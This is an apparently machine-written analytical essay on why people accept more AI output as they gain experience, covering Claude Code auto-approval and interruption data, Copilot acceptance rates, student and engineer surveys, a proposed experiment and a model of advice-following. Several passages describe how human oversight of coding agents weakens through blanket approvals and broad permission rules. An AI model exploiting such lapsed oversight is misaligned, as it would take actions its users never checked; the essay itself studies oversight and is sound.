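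Others accept a draft to save effort. The man at the charity may suspect that a figure is wrong but not want to open the accounts at six in the evening. Unlike someone with too much trust, he doesn't believe the draft is right. People may also want something other than accuracy from a draft, such as ideas, speed or a rough version that a colleague will rewrite.

Acceptance can also rise without anyone changing their mind or habits. An update may make the software insert its drafts automatically. Newcomers who dislike the drafts may also quit before they count as experienced (a selection effect).

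The table shows how experienced users should differ from newcomers if each explanation were the whole story.

| Explanation | Wrong output | Later edits | Time spent checking | When mistakes matter more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unearned trust | They accept more of it | Fewer | Less | They still check little |
| Justified learning | They catch more where the tool often fails, but may miss more elsewhere | Fewer, because they accept mostly good output | Less overall, but more on weak spots | They check more |
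| Accepting first, revising later | They accept more at first but correct it before they finish | More | More, after accepting | They revise more |
| Saving effort | They accept more, especially when checking is laborious | Fewer | Less | They check more |
| Other goals | They accept more if it doesn't affect the goal | Depends on the goal | Less | They check more if accuracy becomes the goal |
| Product settings | They accept more without deciding to | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Little changes unless they change the setting |
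| Selection | They accept as much as they did when they were new | Same as when new | Same as when new | Same as when new |

Too much trust and saving effort both lead people to check and edit less, so most logs don't show which is the cause. The two should lead to different behavior when a mistake would do more harm. If a charity worker is sure an AI draft is right, they have no reason to check it against the accounts, even when it is for the largest donor, but if they had been skipping that check to save effort, they now have a reason to do it.

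It is hard to tell from the number of mistakes people miss whether they have learned, with good reason, to check less. Someone who is right to check less will still miss a few, so researchers need to know which mistakes people miss and how much time they save by not checking everything. Several explanations for accepting more AI output can also be true of the same person at once.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

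Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise its coding tool, Claude Code, as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks permission before actions such as running a command, but users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

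On this figure alone, experienced users seem to have become less careful, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

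This is a reasonable way to supervise programming, because people can test the code before they release it. The rise in interruptions also shows that experienced users as a group still step in. But Anthropic's interpretation holds only if the people who turned on auto-approval are the ones who interrupt more, and the two averages don't establish that.

Suppose that experienced users run 40 percent of their sessions on full auto-approval. They interrupt 5 percent of turns in those sessions and 12 percent in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, these users interrupt about 9 percent of turns overall, as in Anthropic's data. In the fully auto-approved sessions, they would interrupt no more often than newcomers do, and all the extra interruptions would come from sessions in which they still approve some actions by hand.

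The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Experienced users probably have longer turns, since they give Claude more freedom and may give it bigger jobs. Suppose a newcomer's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average two. Over 100 turns, the newcomer interrupts 5 times in 100 minutes and the experienced user 9 times in 200 minutes, which is slightly less often per minute of Claude's work. Anthropic's post gives turn lengths only for all users together, so readers can't adjust the interruption rates for turn length.

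Many interruptions are not corrections either. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

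If these shares are the same for both groups, newcomers supplied context or corrections in about 1.6 percent of turns and experienced users in about 2.9 percent. Some of these interruptions would only have added information the user forgot to give at the start.

Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Its data make this likely, since people interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks than on simple ones.

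It is also unclear whether more interruptions are a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this decline as progress and the rise among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations could be right, because a better tool needs less help and an attentive user steps in when needed. But researchers then can't tell from the number of interruptions alone whether people are supervising well. They would have to identify Claude's mistakes and count how many of them users caught before the code went into use.

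### Defaults, habits and heavy users

Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from the product's design. Every user starts with manual approval, so the share who have switched it off is almost certain to grow as people discover the setting and some of them prefer it. If Claude Code had started with auto-approval on, cautious users would have had to find the setting to turn it off, and the share using auto-approval might have fallen instead.

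On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A log from September would therefore show far fewer manual approvals than one from July, even if users' opinions of Claude had not changed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which casts doubt on how carefully newcomers review each action. If they mostly click "yes" out of habit, they lose little supervision when they switch to auto-approval. In a test with planted dangerous commands, people also became worse at stopping them as a session went on, which suggests tiredness or habit more than trust built up over months.

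Most commands are harmless and people should approve them, so an approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic makes the same point, although it published the figure to justify replacing manual approval. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They seem to look harder at a decision that affects everything after it, or they may have more opinions about plans than about commands. Either way, the same person can appear trusting or critical depending on whether a researcher counts commands or plans.

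Even "full auto-approval" leaves out people who have given up most manual checks. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. If someone relied on such a rule but approved one other action by hand, the session would presumably not count as fully auto-approved.

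The users at the right-hand end of the February curve are also unusual. The curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so nobody had been a user for more than five months. Reaching 750 sessions in that time meant averaging about five a day. The newcomers at the left-hand end include people who tried Claude Code a few times and stopped. The heaviest users may have wanted to delegate whole jobs from their first day.

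The people who keep using a new AI tool are not always those with the most AI experience. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied engineers at Microsoft as the company introduced Claude Code and Copilot CLI, a similar tool from GitHub. Engineers who had already used GitHub's Copilot assistant in their code editor were more likely to try Copilot CLI, with odds 49 percent higher after 1 to 14 days of earlier use and 83 percent higher after 60 days or more. But their odds of continuing to use it were 12 to 15 percent lower than those of engineers who had never used the editor version, perhaps because they already had a tool they liked. Researchers therefore have to measure who leaves instead of assuming that selection favours people who like AI tools.

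### Acceptance rates for code suggestions

GitHub Copilot's original feature suggests code while a programmer types. Its acceptance rate is the share of the suggestions they see that programmers accept. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a company blog post, reported that this rate matched users' own sense of their productivity better than other measures did, including how many suggestions they kept. So the metric became popular because it tracked how productive people felt, but people can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

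Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) studied the acceptance rates of 934,533 Copilot users in *Sea Change in Software Development*. ITPro's news article on the study, *GitHub*, reports that people accepted 28.9 percent of suggestions in their first three months and 32.1 percent in the next three, and that the rate neared 34 percent in the sixth month. Dohmke and colleagues interpret the increase as growing productivity and say that developers trust Copilot more as they use it. The increase could also mean that developers stop checking suggestions, and the acceptance rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

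The increase also appeared when the researchers compared each developer with the same developer at an earlier date. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's comparisons of different people, because it removes lasting differences between those who started early and those who started late. But it can't separate a developer's growing experience from any improvements GitHub made to Copilot over the same period, and the researchers credit both for the increase.

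Researchers could try to separate the effect of experience from the effect of changes to Copilot by comparing, on a single day, people who started in January with people who started in June. Everyone would be using the same version. But the January group might have been keener or more skilled from the start, so a difference between the groups might not be due to experience. To avoid both problems, researchers would have to assign start dates at random.

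The increase of about five percentage points is small compared with the differences between individuals. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), 21 programmers saw 1,024 Copilot suggestions and accepted 34 percent, but one person accepted only 14 percent and another 61 percent. With differences that large, the average could rise by several points if a modest number of the users who accept few suggestions stopped using the tool.

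The acceptance rate could also rise if people moved to different work. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) found that people accepted more suggestions in JavaScript and Python than in some other languages. Suppose a developer always accepts 25 percent of suggestions in one language and 35 percent in another. If she gets four-fifths of her suggestions in the first language, her overall rate is 27 percent. If a new project reverses that split, her rate rises to 33 percent. That is a larger increase than the average Copilot user's over six months, with no change in how much she trusts the tool.

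Developers with more programming experience, by contrast, accepted fewer suggestions. Dohmke and colleagues divided developers into five groups by how active they had been on GitHub's code-hosting site before they started using Copilot. The least active group accepted 31.9 percent of suggestions and the most active 26.2 percent. The researchers take this to mean that less experienced developers benefit more. They may be right, since beginners have more to gain from a suggestion, but beginners may also be worse at spotting a bad one.

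More recent figures are similar to the early ones. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a study at the software company ZoomInfo, where developers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions. But acceptance rates may soon become harder to compare over time. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) proposes predicting which suggestions a developer would reject and not showing them. If a developer accepts 30 of 100 suggestions and the software withholds 40 that she would have rejected, her acceptance rate rises from 30 to 50 percent (30 of 60), even though she accepts the same code.

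### What happens after someone accepts

An acceptance rate counts a suggestion when a person accepts it. A programmer may accept ten lines because correcting them is easier than typing them, then delete six. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises a trial by Becker and colleagues in which developers using the AI code editor Cursor accepted less than 44 percent of what the AI generated and spent 9 percent of their time cleaning up its code. Acceptance data alone would not have included that cleanup.

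How people accept AI suggestions may matter more than how many they accept. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) compared weaker and stronger students who were adding to an existing program. The weaker students spent significantly more of their code-writing time pasting code from Copilot's chat window. The stronger students tended to spend more of theirs accepting suggestions as they typed, although that difference could be due to chance. Counting all accepted code together would mix these two ways of working.

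*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people accept more to save effort. In the study, 54 students built a website, either with an AI agent that edited the code for them or with a chatbot whose suggestions they had to put in themselves. Students who used the agent understood their code less well. Low-effort habits, such as pasting in prompts and accepting edits automatically, were also linked to weaker understanding. The students noticed that they understood less, but they still preferred agents because agents were quick and easy to use.

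Too much trust doesn't explain that preference very well, because the students knew they were giving up some understanding. A student who wants a working website by Friday may reasonably choose to understand it less. But the study measured understanding, not whether students let the agent's mistakes through.

Professional programmers also want several things at once. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 67 of 99 experienced developers surveyed mentioned software quality, such as correct or readable code, when asked what they valued in using agents. Faster work came up 35 times. One developer with more than 25 years of experience, who was on disability, said agents had made it possible to program again. This developer might accept far more AI code than a colleague because typing is difficult, and still check all of it.

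Depending on the user's goal, useful help can also look like failure. Suppose the man at the charity asks for 20 titles for the annual report, dislikes them all, and then thinks of a good one while reading the list. His acceptance rate is zero, but the chatbot has helped him. If he asks for a rough page to show a designer how much space the text will take, he can accept every word, including the 4,200, without harm unless somebody later mistakes that page for the finished report.

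### Kinds of reliance in student writing

Researchers can ask people why they accept AI output if the reasons can't be found in logs. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, developed a 20-statement questionnaire and gave it to 382 undergraduates at an American university. The questionnaire sorts reliance into four types, based on how much of the thinking writers do themselves and how much of the work they give to the AI.

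| Type of reliance | What the student does |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Plans how to use AI and checks what it produces |
| Instrumental | Hands over limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence |
| Dependent | Hands over most of the work and accepts the output by default |
| Dialogic | Develops ideas in conversation with the AI |

Four students could each submit an essay with a third of its words from a chatbot, yet each could have relied on it differently. Only the third type in the table resembles over-reliance, and even a dependent student may get a correct essay by luck.

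The statements about checking formed a separate scale from those about planning. Students' scores for checking AI output were almost unrelated to their scores for accepting it by default (r = −0.09), though one might expect students who check more to accept less. Hossain and Nawmi take this as evidence that checking and dependence are distinct.

The near-zero correlation between checking and dependence probably understates how much the two conflict. Students who use AI a lot have more chances both to check its output and to accept it, which raises both scores. Dialogic reliance, which requires frequent use, correlated with both checking (0.37) and dependence (0.55). These three correlations imply that, among students with the same dialogic score, the correlation between checking and dependence would be about −0.38. So students who check more seem to be less dependent than others who use AI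 in conversation to a similar degree, though many students still report some of both.

The closest measure of tool experience was a seven-item index of earlier exposure to AI. Students with more exposure scored higher on strategic reliance (r = 0.55), as the learning view predicts. But the exposure index wasn't very reliable, and both scores were self-reported, so students who think well of themselves could score higher on both.

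The 14 students who were interviewed all relied on AI in several ways depending on the task, so a label such as "dependent user" would be misleading. Half said they used to outsource work to AI with little checking, but none described this as a current habit. One said she had used AI for almost all her assignments until she realised she wasn't learning anything. Students may grow out of dependence. They may also find it easier to admit to a fault they have overcome, in which case questionnaires will miss some current cases.

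The motives for using AI sparingly can be hidden too. One student did so because of a disputed accusation of cheating, not because of any plan for learning. Someone reading a log of this student's work could mistake the light use for admirable restraint.

### Engineers who review the code but ask AI first

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software professionals from 17 countries. Most said they would not be comfortable putting AI-written code into a live product without human review. Yet about half said that they often or very often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues. A clear majority said they frequently relied on one instead of engaging with coworkers or meetings.

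A single score for "reliance" would hide this difference. An engineer may inspect every line the AI writes and still depend on it to decide which solution to try. Reviewing the code may not reveal that a better solution existed. At the charity, someone could check each number in a draft but never ask the colleague who knows that the donor cares about schools, not families.

The answers about daily work also suggest that much of this dependence is about convenience. When asked how they would manage without AI tools, 45 people described slower or harder work, and 35 said that losing them would make little or no difference. Some would go back to a search engine. De Souza Santos and colleagues classed 19 answers as signs of over-reliance, including one from a person who would wait until the AI was available again. They use the term for more than accepting wrong output, since a person who waits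 for a reliable tool may make no mistakes.

Engineers with the most years in the profession (not necessarily with AI) put AI ahead of documentation and colleagues less often than others did. The survey recorded only what people said they would do about unreviewed code, which may differ from what they would do under a tight deadline. The researchers did not aim for a representative sample and don't claim that the proportions hold for engineers in general.

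### An experiment to separate the explanations

To rule out selection, researchers would have to randomly assign who gains experience. They could recruit 400 charity workers who have never used AI writing software, give it to a randomly chosen half for three months and put the others on a waiting list. They would then test everyone, including those who stopped using the software. They would give the same test to a separate group who had already used the software for a year by choice.

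After some practice with the software, each person would turn the same 12 AI drafts into reports, with the charity's accounts available in another window. Two drafts would contain a wrong total, a mistake the software often made during the three months, and two others would contain a wrong date, a mistake it rarely made. The researchers would save the text each person first accepted and the report they finally sent, and record how long each person spent looking at the accounts.

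The researchers would also randomly vary the conditions. For half the drafts, a mistake would cost the participant a bonus. For half, the correct figures would appear beside the draft instead of deep in a spreadsheet. Some participants would write a finished report and others a rough version. The software would insert the draft automatically for some participants and only after a click for others.

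Each explanation would then predict a different result:

- **Unearned trust:** people with three months' experience send more wrong figures than the waiting-list group, even when a bonus is at stake and the right figures are beside the draft.
- **Justified learning:** they catch more of the wrong totals, though they may miss more of the wrong dates.
- **Accepting first, revising later:** they accept more wrong figures at first but send no more of them.
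- **Saving effort:** they send more wrong figures when checking is laborious, but not when it is easy or a bonus depends on it.
- **Other goals:** they accept more only when they are writing a rough version.
- **Product settings:** people accept more when the software inserts the draft, whatever their experience.
- **Selection:** the two randomly assigned groups accept equally often, but those who chose to use the software for a year accept more.

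The researchers could help separate trust from saving effort by asking people, before they send a report, how likely it is to contain a wrong figure. Among those who don't check, someone who says 1 percent trusts the draft, while someone who says 30 percent is saving effort. The question might prompt people to check, so the researchers should ask only half the participants.

The experiment could detect a moderate effect with a few hundred people. If the waiting-list group sends 30 percent of the wrong figures and the experienced group sends 40 percent, researchers need about 350 independent judgments per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each person judges four wrong figures, so about 170 people per group would be enough if the correlation between a person's answers is 0.3. Testing whether higher stakes close a gap of that size would take about four times as many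 people if each person faced only one level of stakes, so every participant should work on drafts with and without the bonus.

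## When more reliance means better work, and when it means worse

Suppose such an experiment found that three months of practice made people follow the software more often, whether it was right or wrong. They would accept more of its mistakes but also more of what it got right, so their reports might still improve. Which effect is larger depends on how good the software is compared with the people using it.

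### A simple model of following advice

Suppose a person answers questions with help from an AI. She would be right with probability h on her own, and the AI is right with probability q, independently of her. When they disagree, she follows the AI with probability f, whether it is right or wrong. If they are both wrong, her final answer is wrong.

When the AI is right, she ends up right if she already had the answer (probability h) or if she didn't have it and follows the AI (probability (1 − h)f). When the AI is wrong, she ends up right only if she had the answer and keeps it (probability h(1 − f)). Together:

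accuracy = q[h + (1 − h)f] + (1 − q)h(1 − f)

Most of the terms cancel when multiplied out, which leaves:

accuracy = h + f(q − h)

If a user never follows the AI, her accuracy is h, and if she always follows it, her accuracy is q. Her accuracy changes linearly from h to q as she follows the AI more often, so following it more helps exactly when q is greater than h.

The table shows what happens to someone who is right 60 percent of the time when working alone. The last column shows how many questions out of 100 she switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

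| AI's accuracy | How often she follows it | Her accuracy | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 68% | 4.8 |
| 80% | 70% | 74% | 8.4 |
| 40% | 40% | 52% | 14.4 |
| 40% | 70% | 46% | 25.2 |

Over-reliance rises by three-quarters in both cases, but her work gets better with the good AI and worse with the bad one. The good AI gets 32 questions right that she gets wrong, and she gets 12 right that it gets wrong, so following it more often gains her more correct answers than it loses. With the bad AI, those numbers are 16 and 36.

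The rule holds even if she and the AI tend to fail on the same questions. They would then disagree less often, but the AI would still win more of the disagreements whenever q exceeds h. (For numerical estimates, the weight of advice plays much the same part as f.)

Both h and q vary. The same chatbot may do better than a newcomer to the charity but worse than the colleague who compiled the accounts. It may also be good at one task and bad at the next. An experiment with management consultants, for example, included a task beyond the AI's abilities.

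### Telling right advice from wrong

Most people don't follow right and wrong advice equally often. Let r be how often a person follows right advice when her own answer is wrong, and w how often she follows wrong advice when her own answer is right. The formula becomes:

accuracy = h + q(1 − h)r − (1 − q)hw

Anna followed right advice 90 percent of the time and wrong advice 10 percent, while Ben followed both half the time. If each is right 60 percent of the time alone, Anna scores 87.6 percent with the good AI and 70.8 percent with the bad one. Ben scores 70 and 50 percent. He would do better to copy the good AI every time and ignore the bad one. With either AI, Anna scores higher than she or the AI would alone.

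The difference between r and w is therefore the skill that matters, and how often someone follows advice overall tells us little about it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the extremes for an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. She is always right if she rejects only its mistakes, but right only a third of the time if she rejects only correct advice.

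A staff member doesn't have to recognise each mistake to do better than chance. Suppose half the charity's questions are about dates, which the chatbot gets right 80 percent of the time, and half are about totals, which it gets right 40 percent of the time. If she gets 60 percent of each kind right on her own, she will score 60 percent overall by following the chatbot equally often on both, however often that is. If she always follows it on dates and never on totals, she will score 70 percent. She may learn to do this from experience, provided somebody tells her which answers were wrong.

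Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish two reasons people fall short of the best possible score. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, the man who scores 70 percent follows the chatbot in about 46 percent of disagreements. A colleague who follows it just as often, but at random, has no reliance loss. He scores 60 percent because of a 10-point discrimination loss.

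Guo and colleagues also point out that the usual method, counting mistakes, can wrongly label people as over-reliant. People who do better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, would gain by following it more. Yet researchers often find that most of these people's mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that they over-relied. Guo and colleagues therefore call people over-reliant only if they follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would.

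They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. By this stricter definition the participants did over-rely, but that lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination. This fits the simple model, in which following the AI more or less often hardly changes the score when q and h are nearly equal. The main analysis compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who knew more than any real person could, which exaggerates the possible gains, but the researchers report the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark.

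In another experiment they reanalysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker who already had the AI's answers would have gained little from seeing the people's own. When the AI is that much better, people can do well by copying it.

### Rejecting advice from a better adviser

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured how much people lose by rejecting good advice. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings, each with an AI's verdict on the price. According to three car experts, 12 of the 16 verdicts were right.

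Participants overrode correct advice from the AI in 20.8 percent of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. Overrides therefore caused more than twice as many mistakes as they corrected, and participants' accuracy was about 64 percent, compared with 75 percent for the AI.

These figures make people look worse at spotting mistakes than they were, because the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Participants rejected about 28 percent of the right advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they rejected wrong advice at only 1.4 times the rate of right advice, and they would have needed more than three times the rate to beat an AI that accurate.

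Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the car's specifications.

| | Verdict only | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The group with the full display caught fewer of the AI's mistakes but still made better decisions, as the model predicts when the AI is better than the person. The separate verdicts were most persuasive when they agreed, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right.

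The experiment also asked participants how familiar they were with AI, which is close to asking about experience. Those who rated themselves as more familiar did not make clearly better decisions (p = 0.19). Because participants saw the AI's verdict from the start, the experiment did not measure how well they would have done alone.

### Is it a bias to follow AI advice?

Some researchers attribute people's tendency to follow an AI's mistakes to anchoring bias. Collins argues that this is the wrong name for a reasonable response to useful information. In the second student-grades experiment he discusses (Rastogi and colleagues, 2022), people did worse with the AI than without it on the cases it got wrong. The researchers took this as evidence that anchoring bias does harm. Collins replies that people could have avoided this only by ignoring the AI completely, although the experimenters had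 told them it was 85 percent accurate.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a person who is right 60 percent of the time disagrees with an AI on a yes-or-no question. If the AI is 85 percent accurate, it will be right in 79 percent of these disagreements. The AI in this experiment was right about 60 percent of the time, so it would have been right in only half of them. People who followed it were acting sensibly on false information about its accuracy.

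Collins also finds that when the AI was right, people did much better with it than without it. Whatever made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, such as more time to decide, also made them less likely to follow its good advice. Since the AI was about as accurate as the people, overall accuracy hardly changed.

He thinks people more often anchor too *little*. In data from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), people who chose to use a forecasting model and could change ten of its forecasts made larger errors than the model alone. He also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone, except in creative work.

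The best reply is that following informative advice is reasonable, but people may not give it the right weight. Someone who weighs evidence properly should reach the same answer whatever order it comes in. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested this by showing people the same number either before or after some background information, then asking for an estimate. Estimates were about half as far from the number as the true value was when the number came first, and about two-thirds as far when it came second. The number was equally informative in both cases, so a rational response to its content can't explain the difference.

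That experiment did not involve AI advice, and the evidence on AI is less clear. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately and others made their own first. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy, although Guo and colleagues question how similar the two groups were.

Rosbach and colleagues found that under time pressure, pathologists gave more weight to the AI's estimate (a coefficient of 0.48, up from 0.41) and less to their own earlier estimate. They interpret this as stronger anchoring. But a hurried pathologist has less time to examine the image, which is a good reason to rely more on the AI. The result is therefore compatible with Collins's argument.

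He is right that a person who follows a wrong answer isn't necessarily biased, and that many people would do better if they followed AI more. But his remedy works only if the AI is better than the person. When they are about equally good, as in the student-grades experiment, people wouldn't gain anything by anchoring more strongly on the AI's answers. They would improve only by getting better at telling when the AI is right.

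### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, to support one's own reasoning.

In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

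| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given its wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, presumably much more often than a normal chatbot would have been on such puzzles. By Collins's argument, people who trusted it were relying sensibly on what they knew about chatbots.

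Even with this unreliable chatbot, people solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, more than they did without it. If they had used it the same way regardless of its accuracy, access would have lowered their scores only if it was right less than 36 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy, they would have solved about 69 percent of the puzzles, far fewer than the roughly 95 percent they would have solved by copying every answer.

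More worryingly, people with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77 percent, compared with 65 percent without it), and their confidence did not clearly fall as they received more wrong answers.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half the participants for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants overrode the AI's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92 percent of the time compared with 88, so people can evidently become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This differs from the pattern Collins noticed, in which people who followed bad advice less often also followed good advice less often.

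But they also became much better at the puzzles. On a puzzle without the chatbot, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the others. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can easily reject an answer of 10 cents. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it doesn't show which helped.

Shaw doesn't think following AI is always a failure, though the word "surrender" makes it sound like one. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes him as saying that it "can be adaptive, improving accuracy and speed of reasoning". The logs can't show how much thought people gave to an answer before they accepted it.

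### Creative writing

Creative work usually has no right answer, but we can still ask whether people write better when they use more of an AI's text. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people, mostly students in Venice, to write a text of about 150 words on what they would create if they could do it just by thinking. Of these, 212 people chosen at random could use ChatGPT. Four people who did not know about the AI rated the creativity of each text from 1 to 10.

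Texts by people with access to ChatGPT scored about 6.1 on average, compared with about 5.7 for those without access. The gain appeared only among people who sent ChatGPT at least one message. They chose to use it, so they may have differed from those who didn't. But access was assigned at random, so the overall difference between the two groups is good evidence that access helped.

Among people with access to ChatGPT, those whose final text overlapped more with its replies received higher scores from raters. An extra 0.1 of overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with about 0.09 more points for creativity. Asking ChatGPT for ideas had no clear benefit apart from this overlap. Heavier reliance was therefore associated with higher-rated work, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much people copied, so copying may not have caused the higher scores.

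Scores rose with the number of messages up to about eight and then fell. The estimate comes from a curve with a squared term, and people sent only about three messages on average, so the fall rests on few heavy users and may not be real. (The curve relating AI background to reliance has the same weakness.)

The AI also seemed to make differences in ability matter less. A test of creative thinking, in which people name words that are as unrelated as possible, predicted people's scores without ChatGPT but not with it. The gap between two people's scores also shrinks in the simple model as both follow the same AI more often.

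People who had used AI more often in the past year relied on it more. Each step up a six-step scale, such as from once a week to more than once a week, was associated with 0.063 more overlap, partly because frequent users were more likely to use ChatGPT at all. If both relationships were causal, going from monthly to more-than-daily use would add about 0.19 to the overlap and 0.16 points to the score, a very small gain.

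Atzori and colleagues leave open whether frequent users had learned to use AI well or had become less critical of it. Their task can't settle this because it involved an imaginary invention, which contains no facts to get wrong. A donor letter might also score high for creativity even if its figure of 4,200 families were wrong.

### Experts who delegate more

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, found that people who knew more about a task handed over more of the work and succeeded more often. Claude read the transcripts and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task.

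| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (experts) |
| Words Claude wrote per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all others) |

This can be consistent with the simple model, in which people who are better at a task have less to gain from an AI, because a coding session involves many decisions and people can follow Claude on some and not on others. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. She has good reason to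 leave the code to Claude and check the accounting herself.

Her knowledge also makes Claude's output better, because she can say precisely what she wants. In the model, her knowledge raises both her ability to tell right output from wrong and q, the AI's accuracy, which therefore depends partly on who is using it.

The comparisons controlled for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make a capable person look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether people used the code afterwards. The study defined an expert as someone who knows the task, even if they had never used Claude Code.

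### What stronger models change

As models improve, q rises, and rejecting their advice does more harm to accuracy. Suppose Anna still gets 60 percent of questions right alone, but the AI now gets 95 percent right instead of 80. If she judges advice as well as before, her accuracy rises from 87.6 to 93.9 percent. She used to beat the AI, but now she would do slightly better by copying it, because on 100 questions she corrects 2.7 of its mistakes and rejects 3.8 of its right answers.

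The mistakes that remain may also be harder to spot, since a better AI presumably stops making the obvious ones first. Suppose Anna now accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers that she would have got right alone, instead of 10 percent. She loses 2.4 right answers per 100 questions, twice as many as with the weaker AI, even though the better AI makes only a quarter as many mistakes. Her overall accuracy still rises, to 91.8 percent.

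The evidence that people would miss such mistakes is indirect. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, people were about as confident in their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. In a study by Beck and colleagues, people who checked emissions figures caught most typing errors but less than a third of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Neither study compared weaker and stronger models.

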